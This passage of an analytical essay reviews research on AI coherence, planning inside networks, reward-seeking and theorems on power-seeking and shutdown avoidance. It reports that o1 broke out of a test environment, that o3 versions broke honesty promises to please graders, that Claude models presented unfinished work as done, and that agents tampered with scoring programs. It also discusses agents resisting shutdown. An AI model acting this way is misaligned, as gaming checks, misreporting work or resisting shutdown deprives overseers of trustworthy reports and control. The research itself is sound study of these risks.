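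This result helps defenders of ideal-agent theory in a way that coherence theorems don't. It assumes only competence, not consistent preferences, and it recovers how the environment actually works, whereas one can fit a utility function even to the randomly twitching robot.

But in the theorem, a "world model" is only a set of probabilities that an outsider can calculate from the agent's choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators. The theorem covers every possible design, including an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. Such a table would contain a world model in this sense without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

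### Looking for plans inside networks

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it plans. One study that Richens and colleagues cite, by Thomas Bush and others in 2025, examined a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in planner. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from its internal activity which squares the player would later cross and where each box would go. When they changed that activity to encode a different route, the player took the new route. This is stronger evidence of planning than predicting the moves alone, because it shows that the network acts on the plan. Earlier experiments had found that this kind of network solves more puzzles if it gets extra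 time to compute before its first move.

A similar result comes from chess. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero without its usual search. In puzzle positions with one clear best line, a classifier that read the network's activity could predict the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. Disturbing the activity on the square where that later move would land also impaired the network's choice of its current move to an unusual degree.

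In language models, the best-known case is rhyme. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model activated an internal feature for "rabbit", then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for another word, it usually wrote toward that word instead.

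So training can produce some consequentialist cognition without anyone designing it, and critics who describe networks as nothing but habits are wrong about at least these cases. But these plans cover only a few moves, one puzzle, or one line of verse, and they don't persist after the puzzle or poem ends.

### Finishing a task and keeping a goal

The theorem about world models has the same limit, because its agent receives a goal as an input. The agent can be given the goal of making the door open at most 30 times, or more than 30 times, and it will work toward either. It could be extremely good at both without having a goal that lasts from one request to the next.

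Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this argument against Soares. A system may be excellent at working out which action would produce the most X, and just as good at doing this for Y when asked. The combined system then pursues X in Soares's sense, but its user can change what it pursues by changing the request. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on a system having goals that people can't easily change. Christiano also noted that AI was already getting better at longer tasks, so if this ability were as closely tied to such goals as Soares claimed, their absence in current models should count as evidence against his claim.

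Another commenter described how an AI might complete a long project without having a long-range goal. Suppose a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how promising it looks for a six-month project. Training on those ratings rewards actions that look good to the rater, and the AI need not care what happens in month six. The commenter granted that this might greatly reduce performance, since the rater may not recognize the best move. A later reviewer of Soares's essay added that an AI might want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict, as it does in many people.

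An AI whose goal ends with its task can still cause trouble before the task is done. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That behavior doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task. An AI might show the resistance Soares predicts if someone tried to stop it in the middle of a six-month project, even if it would not object to being switched off once it finished.

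Christiano did think that lasting goals could develop, but by a different route. A system that earns high reward across many different training tasks may come to pursue reward itself, or something that accompanied reward in all of them, because that is what the tasks have in common. This tendency would grow with general competence, not with skill at long tasks in particular. If Christiano is right, developers could give a system longer projects without making its goals steadier, but training it on a wider mixture of short tasks could make them steadier.

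## Have AI systems become more coherent as they became more capable?

The two best-known attempts to measure this seem to disagree, but they measure different kinds of consistency, and the same model could do well by one standard and badly by the other. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models' mistakes are sometimes less consistent than smaller models'. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models' preferences fit a utility function better.

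### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

Hägele and colleagues, who did their work in a research program run by Anthropic, wanted to know how very capable AI will fail. It might steadily pursue a goal that its makers didn't intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal. They gave a model the same task about 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average result, and variance is how much the single results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

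$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a coding task has one automatic test, and a run scores 1 if its code passes and 0 if it fails. A model that fails all 30 times has an error-incoherence of 0, because it gets the same wrong result every time. A model that passes 27 times has an average score of 0.9, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its error-incoherence is 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09), or 90%. With a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. With many tests, it is roughly the chance that another run would pass the test behind a randomly chosen failure. A high value therefore doesn't mean that a model is bad, since the model that passes 27 times is far more useful than the one that never passes.

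In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which were all recent at the time. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the same split suited to probabilities and let the frontier models state how likely each answer was, so that a model could express doubt without guessing.

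### Longer reasoning and larger models

Their clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average, and on the software repairs it rose with the number of actions. More mistakes on harder tasks would not be enough to produce this result, although one reader thought it trivial for that reason. A mistake that a model makes in every run counts as bias, and if every test simply became harder to pass, error-incoherence on the coding tasks would fall.

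Difficulty could still explain the pattern in other ways, so Hägele and colleagues also compared each model's attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors varied more. Larger reasoning budgets, however, made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, so perhaps attempts that have already gone off track tend to run longer.

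Another critic has offered an explanation that would apply to any model. On many questions, a short argument may be able to reach only the right answer or one tempting wrong one, while a long derivation has enough steps to end at any of the wrong answers. Errors would then agree across short attempts but not across long ones. The experiment establishes the correlation but can't show whether it comes from this effect or from a loss of coherence in the model.

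The results for model size are mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. In Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest, according to an online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The "Hot Mess" paper's abstract emphasizes cases where larger models were more incoherent, but Hägele and colleagues more fairly describe the relationship as inconsistent in their own online summary.

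In a controlled experiment, they also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves downhill in small steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network read its current position as a string of digits, wrote the next step, and then continued from its own predictions. Larger networks ended nearer the bottom, and their bias shrank faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

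According to the online critique, the small networks missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were heading somewhere else. A commenter defended the experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target first. But every training example led toward the same point, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong target. The experiment shows how skill at imitating an optimizer grows with network size, but it can't show whether a model trained on ambiguous rewards will acquire the goal its developers intended.

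The idea predates the paper. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later co-wrote the paper, asked a small group of scientists to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. The instructions for judging coherence asked both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the critique noted that these are different questions. A thermostat does better than Google on the first because it has only one simple aim, but a company can have many complicated aims without working against itself.

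### Different answers, one goal

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly objects that variation between runs isn't what people mean by incoherence when they worry about AI. In its example, a model has a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. More than 99.9% of the model's error comes from variance, so it is almost perfectly incoherent by the "Hot Mess" measure, yet it hardly ever fails. A rock, which responds the same way to every question, is perfectly coherent by the same measure.

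A model can also vary its answers while pursuing one goal, so its measured coherence depends on what researchers count as the outcome. Suppose an AI adviser favors a particular insurance plan whatever the customer needs, and researchers ask it the same question 30 times. It recommends that plan every time, but in ten runs it praises the plan's price, in ten it warns about floods, and in ten it casts doubt on a rival company's finances. The adviser looks incoherent if the researchers score its arguments, but if they score its recommendations, the variance is zero and all the error is bias.

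For most of their tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored something definite, such as a multiple-choice answer or a passed test. For the open-ended safety questions, they converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and measured how far the answers spread out. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every run to one question about being disconnected. That may well have been confusion, but 30 different arguments for staying connected would also have spread out. Variation can even be the best policy, as in matching pennies, where a player who wants only to win should show heads half the time, at random.

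Conversely, the traveler who pays for three taxi rides in a circle may do the same thing in all 30 runs. The traveler's error-incoherence is then 0, even though no ranking of the cities fits their preferences.

One of the paper's authors responded to the critique, saying that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

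The measure still has some bearing on dangerous goals. A commenter who defended the paper argued that a system with powerful general planning and a wrong goal would usually fail consistently, because it would work out the best action for its goal and take it. Frequent random failures are then some evidence against this kind of system, though even the defender thought a fair summary would call the evidence extremely weak. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined targets and believe that their models' training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for these tasks, so a consistent wrong goal had little chance to appear. A model hiding its aims would also give the right answers while researchers were measuring it.

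Another commenter asked how anyone could believe that AI is becoming less coherent when the industry is excited about its growing ability to complete long tasks. The two trends are compatible because METR's time horizon grows when agents succeed more often, while error-incoherence concerns only the makeup of the remaining failures. If a model's pass rate on a task with one test rises from 10% to 90%, for example, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%. The growing time horizon is better evidence for the prediction that coherence improves first within long tasks, since an agent that kept undoing its own work would seldom finish.

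### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues tested coherence as decision theory defines it. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones two descriptions at a time, and told each model to reply only with the letter of the outcome it preferred. They asked about each pair several times and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favor whichever option comes first.

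Real choices are noisy, so they did not expect one fixed number per outcome to explain them. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance that the language model prefers *x* to *y* is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a rival outcome has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and checked how well they predicted the rest.

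The predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test used to measure capability. MMLU doesn't test preferences, so the result is not circular. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

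This alone would prove little, because any rule that gives each option its own score avoids cycles. A model that always picked the longer description would have no cycles, and the length of the text would be a perfect utility function for it. But some other tests are harder to pass by accident. The researchers asked about gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This also held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was about the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by the chances the model gave them.

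In another test, each of two starting situations led to a good or a bad outcome, with stated probabilities. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a situation with a 70% chance of the good outcome should be worth 0.7. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, as if the models valued the situations for what they led to. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. The models may have relied on learned associations between causes and effects instead of calculating from the stated probabilities.

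The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. This suggests that something like a utility exists inside the network, as the mentalistic reading of decision theory requires. However, this is weaker evidence than changing the activity and seeing the behavior change, as researchers did with the Sokoban network.

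### Where the preference tests fall short

A model that has to reply "A" or "B" can't say it has no preference, so each answer satisfies completeness by design. Thornley thinks agents can safely violate this axiom. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, and found that larger models made more definite choices that stayed the same when the options were reordered. But a model that chooses each option half the time might be indifferent between them or might have a preferential gap, and repeating the same question can't distinguish the two.

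The consistency is also less impressive outside the test. In one analysis, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. They take this to show that the choices reveal hidden values, but it is equally good evidence that the model's preferences depend on the form of the question, which is the kind of incoherence that critics of ideal-agent theory point to. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. This share rose with capability, but the utility function still failed to predict many decisions.

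On one measure, larger models moved away from the usual ideal of preferences that stay consistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. An agent with consistent preferences discounts money by the same fraction for each month of delay. GPT-4o's choices instead fitted a hyperbolic curve, which discounts money by a much larger fraction for the first months than for later ones. The hyperbolic curve fitted better as models grew.

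Suppose, for example, that an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2*n* when it has to wait *n* months. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, because the latter is worth only about $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth about $306 and $294 to it. After 12 months, it will prefer the $1,000 and will pay a small fee to switch. Humans tend to discount in the same way. The models may have learned the pattern from human writing, in which case better learning made them less like an ideal agent in this respect.

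### Why both results can hold

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model that chooses the parrot 84% of the time answers inconsistently from run to run, but it fits the utility function perfectly if the formula predicts 84%. Its choices can therefore be coherent on average even though any single one is unreliable, like those of a person who likes tea a little more than coffee and orders coffee one day in six.

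The studies also used different kinds of tasks. A preference test requires a one-letter answer, while a software repair requires a long series of actions in which early mistakes affect later ones. An AI could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still lose track of what it was doing halfway through a repair. That would matter for the limit reply, because ideal-agent theory assumes that an agent both has consistent aims and acts on them well. The findings would conflict only if, on the same task, a larger model had more consistent aims by one measure but pursued them less consistently by the other, and these studies share no such task.

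It is surprising that the preferences became more consistent, because if pressure to avoid losses were the cause, a model's opinions about parrots and property rights should have been the last to improve. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the preferences come largely from the text used in pretraining. They also found that larger models had utilities more similar to one another, which fits this explanation. A model that has learned human writing better may represent what people value more consistently and answer accordingly. Its stated preferences would then become more coherent without any pressure to avoid losses, but the same preferences might not govern what it does in a long project.

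### One aim across many tasks

Christiano suggested that varied training could teach a system to pursue reward itself, which would be another route to coherence. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this happened to OpenAI's o3. They studied versions saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Such a model is hard to tell apart from a well-behaved one because graders usually reward what the developers want.

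To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% if they believed it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the biggest change was that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

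The researchers checked whether models became more suggestible in general during training. In 14 coding tests, they taught models invented style preferences, such as how to write loops, and attributed them to graders, users or developers. The influence of the grader's preferences tended to grow over the training run, while the relative influence of other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, an open model that had been rewarded for cheating on tests shifted toward the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

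This is evidence of a single aim across tasks. The hypothesis that the late model does what it thinks the grader wants predicts its choices about both honesty and loops. Without it, we would need a separate habit to explain each. But the trend appeared only on some tasks and varied in strength. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a given kind of input, since it may think about graders on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. It is also unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this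 result.

Researchers have begun to work out when training should spread a trait that the reward never targeted. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that George Price devised in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. Suppose a model mentions its grader in half of its attempts at a task, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training made the model repeat each kind of attempt in proportion to its successes, the share that mention the grader would rise from 50% to 60%. This would happen even if mentioning the grader didn't help and only tended to accompany careful work.

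Variety in training matters because training on other tasks doesn't reinforce a habit that suits only one. Suppose a model is 1,000 times as likely to use a task's own special trick as to reason about what the grader wants. Both work equally well, and each success makes the model 1.1 times as likely to use the same approach again. After 100 rounds of a single task, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 100 rounds instead cover 100 different tasks, each trick is reinforced only once, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced every round and grows by a factor of about 13,800. It ends up about 12 times as common as the trick. *Physics of RL* finds a similar effect in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

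Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. The argument from variety gives a reason to expect some general aim to displace special habits, but it doesn't show that this aim will be reward. Doing what the developers intended also works across many tasks, and it earns the same reward when the grader is accurate.

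### Habits at the frontier

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes what this may look like in daily use, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models often stopped early, left out the difficult parts and presented the work as finished. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. The essay calls this pattern seeking apparent success and considers it fairly general across tasks, but attributes most of it to "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training" rather than one coherent goal. This is the impression of one experienced user who was pushing the models unusually hard. If the essay is right, these models want to look successful largely in the as-if sense.

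Capability alone does not determine these dispositions, because models of similar ability behave differently. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to record how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also among the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8%.

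The UK government's AI Security Institute had already found no link between capability and cheating in its own tests of hacking skills. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. CyberScoop reported that the Institute's researchers think how developers train and align a model determines how much it cheats. A cheating rate doesn't measure coherence, since a model might cheat from habit or in pursuit of a steady aim. But if training and alignment also determine how coherent a model is, forecasters would need to know how developers trained a future system as well as how capable it is.

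## How close to optimal must a system be for the theory's conclusions to apply?

If training makes future systems more coherent but still leaves them well short of the ideal, ideal-agent theory can describe them only if its conclusions also hold for imperfect agents. The conclusion that worries people most is that a capable agent would avoid being switched off and seek power, meaning it would favor actions that keep more options or resources available because these help with many different goals. Several theorists have proved versions of this, and some of the proofs cover agents that are far from perfect.

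### Counting goals

Suppose Pac-Man can turn left into a ghost and die, or turn right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In four of them a fruit gets the 10, so a perfect player turns right. The count is the same for any three different values.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of counting into a general theory. Its theorems cover environments with finitely many states and an agent that always follows the best possible policy. Any assignment of rewards to states can be shuffled among the states. Roughly, if the options after one move include a copy of all the options after another, at least as many of the possible shuffles favor the first move as favor the second. Shutdown is usually a state that leads only back to itself. Turner and colleagues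 conclude that, for most shuffles, an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future will avoid shutdown if it can.

Turner et al. caution in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. A move that leaves more options open isn't always better. In one small environment, the first of two moves can lead to three end points and the second to only two of those three. The second is the right choice for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals, because the first takes a detour to reach the same two end points.

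Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They require only that a decision rule be "retargetable", meaning that whenever it leads to the smaller set of outcomes, swapping some of the values would make it lead to the larger set. Many bad decision rules are retargetable. A player who wants the *lowest* value also avoids the ghost in four of the six cases. Another player picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3, which here are the 10 and the 5. This player always survives in the two cases where the ghost is worth 0 and half the time in the other four, which also averages two-thirds. A rule that always turns left is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

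An agent's tendency to survive depends more on choosing by consequences than on choosing well. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except "down" is fatal. An agent that assigns random values to the moves themselves will pick a fatal one 80% of the time. But an agent that assigns random values to what the screen will show 1,000 steps later will usually pick "down", because a living player can reach far more screens than a dead one.

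An agent still needs some competence, since it can't aim for outcomes it has no idea how to reach. The 2015 learning algorithm DQN never got out of the game's first room, so changing the rewards outside that room couldn't change its behavior. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. If they are right, systems could become power-seeking as they grow more capable, long before they are close to optimal, which would strengthen the limit reply considerably. But their result is that training would produce power-seeking systems for most settings of the reward, and developers don't choose the reward at random.

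### A margin for error

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies expected utility maximizers with random goals. He assumes that shuffling utilities among outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is, that no range of utilities is impossible, and that the agent cares about something. Under these assumptions, if one choice leaves the agent every option that another would and adds more, the agent is more likely than not to prefer it. He leaves open how much more likely, because that depends on the exact distribution of goals.

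Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. Each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent stays on with probability 3/4.

Now suppose that the agent is only near-optimal, and may make any choice whose utility is within ε of the best. Let *s* be the utility of shutting down. Shutting down is good enough if all three other outcomes are worth less than *s* + ε, which has probability (*s* + ε)³, or 1 if *s* is above 1 − ε. Averaging over all values of *s* gives

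$$P(\text{shutting down is good enough}) = \int_0^{1-\varepsilon} (s+\varepsilon)^3\,ds + \varepsilon = \frac{1}{4} + \varepsilon - \frac{\varepsilon^4}{4}$$

Staying on is good enough unless all three other outcomes are worth less than *s* − ε:

$$P(\text{staying on is good enough}) = 1 - \int_\varepsilon^1 (s-\varepsilon)^3\,ds = 1 - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^4}{4}$$

At ε = 0.1, these probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.84, so staying on is the only acceptable choice in 65% of cases and shutting down in 16%. In the other 19%, both choices are acceptable and the theory makes no prediction.

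| Margin ε | Only staying on is good enough | Only shutting down is good enough | Either is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 6% | 49% |

The forecast weakens gradually, with no threshold at which it suddenly fails. Random choice among near-best outcomes leaves it unchanged, but a consistent leaning toward some of them shifts it. An agent that picks at random among all the outcomes within ε of the best still stays on exactly 3/4 of the time, because this rule treats all four outcomes alike. An agent that defers to people whenever doing so loses no more than 0.1 in value shuts down 35% of the time instead of 25%.

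Giving the agent more options strengthens the forecast, but only up to a limit if the agent can fall short of optimal. With 99 outcomes available after staying on, an optimal agent stays on 99% of the time. With a margin of 0.1, staying on is the only acceptable choice in 89% of cases. No number of extra options can raise this above 90%, because in a tenth of cases shutting down is worth more than 0.9, so nothing can beat it by more than 0.1.

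Ignorance can even reverse the forecast. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going left leads to a choice of two end points and going right to a choice of three. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomical number, so a learner that explores at random will almost certainly never find them. With the same kind of random utilities, a perfect agent goes right 3/5 of the time. A learner that hasn't found those two knows of two end points on the left and one on the right, so it goes left 2/3 of the time. Its average utility is still 0.75, which is 90% of the perfect agent's 0.83.

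### Where the goals come from

Assuming independent, uniform utilities is convenient, but other assumptions can change the answer. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations so that random agents always tend to prefer the more powerful one. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't say which option gives more useful power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

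The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent from such results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that an agent whose values favor shutdown will shut down, no matter how many shuffled versions of those values would favor staying on. One could reply that shuffling represents our ignorance of what the agent values, but developers are not wholly ignorant, because they try to train particular goals into a system.

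Suppose training in the example partly succeeds at this, so that shutdown is always worth between 0.5 and 1 while the other three utilities stay as they were. An optimal agent then stays on 53% of the time instead of 75%. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, it still stays on 98% of the time. A moderate push toward accepting shutdown therefore makes a substantial difference when the agent has few alternatives, but hardly matters when it has many attractive ones.

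Thorstad also questions the counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favor entering it. In the example, 27 dreams with independent utilities would beat the three waking outcomes 90% of the time. So either adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, in which case counting states doesn't predict its choice. The second seems right. A defender can accept it by counting only outcomes that the agent values separately, but the same rule applies to staying on. If the agent regarded its three waking outcomes as equally good, it would stay on only half the time. Counting properly therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which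 the theorems were supposed to let us ignore.

Avoiding shutdown also doesn't amount to taking over the world. Thorstad would find more money useful for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it. Tarsney likewise leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

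### Control, and the slips that erode it

In the example, staying on is attractive because the agent can then choose what happens. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes this kind of control from survival. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random and may concern any feature of the world, including her own choices. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one keeps her alive. With three or more acts, she leans somewhat toward those that leave less to chance. She also leans toward acts that give her more choices later, but Gallow doesn't regard this as a desire for power in any ordinary sense. He finds no general tendency to favor survival or resources.

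The example agrees with him about survival. If the agent stays on but chance picks one of the three outcomes, it prefers staying on only half the time. Between the extremes, suppose that with probability *c* the agent gets the outcome it aims for, and otherwise gets one of the three at random. Its best outcome is worth 3/4 on average and a random one 1/2. Because the utility of shutting down is uniform, the chance that staying on beats it equals the average value of staying on:

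$$P(\text{stays on}) = \frac{3}{4}c + \frac{1}{2}(1-c) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{4}$$

Long tasks make *c* small unless each step is extremely reliable. If an agent makes a ruinous slip in 1% of its steps, it has a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps without one, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100. An agent that knows this about itself would stay on for a 100-step project in 59% of cases, and for a 1,000-step project in barely more than half. For a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 steps, it would have to slip less than once in about 9,500 steps. An agent that repairs nine out of ten slips is as reliable as one that makes a tenth as many.

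These figures depend on what a slip leads to. If a slip left the agent with an outcome worth 0 instead of a random one, the agent would stay on for the 100-step project only 27% of the time, and power-seeking would no longer be the default. An agent that didn't know about its slips would stay on 75% of the time. Overconfident agents can therefore behave more like the theory's ideal agents than agents that judge their limits correctly.

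Small losses add up over many steps. If an agent loses up to 0.001 of the attainable score at each step, it may lose 0.1 of that score over 100 steps and all of it over 1,000. An agent that is close to optimal at every step may therefore be far from optimal on the task as a whole.

### Good on average, unconstrained in rare cases

Developers usually measure a system's average score over many tasks, which gives little information about how the system behaves in rare situations. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a system's average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If someone tries to shut it down in one task out of a thousand, its behavior in that task can lower the average by at most 0.001. The average is therefore compatible with any response to the shutdown attempt, whether the system complies, resists, or does something that serves no purpose.

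An average loss of ε allows a loss of up to ε/*p* in a situation that arises with probability *p*. If shutdown attempts occurred in a tenth of all tasks, an average loss of 0.01 would allow a loss of 0.1 in those tasks. With that margin, staying on is the only acceptable choice in 65% of cases. If shutdown attempts occurred in one task in a hundred, the margin would be 1, and the theory would rule out nothing. A smaller average loss would narrow the margin, but to constrain behavior in a one-in-a-million situation, it would have to be below one millionth.

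A system's average score doesn't show how it will behave in a particular case, which is a problem for both sides of the debate. A system that scores close to the ideal might accept shutdown even though the ideal agent would resist, and a system that behaves well in millions of ordinary tasks might behave terribly in the one that matters. A defender of the theory can reply that a system doesn't have a separate program for every situation, so if it pursues consequences in common cases, it will probably do so in rare ones too. That inference is often reasonable, but it depends on how the system works inside, so the score alone can't support it.

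### Predicting an approximate maximizer

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer could infer about a system's behaviour in new situations if the system chose by predicted consequences. The paper assumes that an agent has an internal model of the world, that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment, and that the agent picks whichever decision is best according to the model. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model.

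In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. For the 40% of patients who naturally have a certain blood pressure, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A second drug then gives every patient that blood pressure. The observer has never seen how the other 60% respond at that blood pressure, so for all the observer knows, the AI may believe that treatment 1 would fail them and treatment 0 would work. In that case, which is the worst for treatment 1, its expected advantage is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4. Because this is negative, the observer can't rule out that the AI will choose treatment 0, even though the AI perfectly maximizes expected utility.

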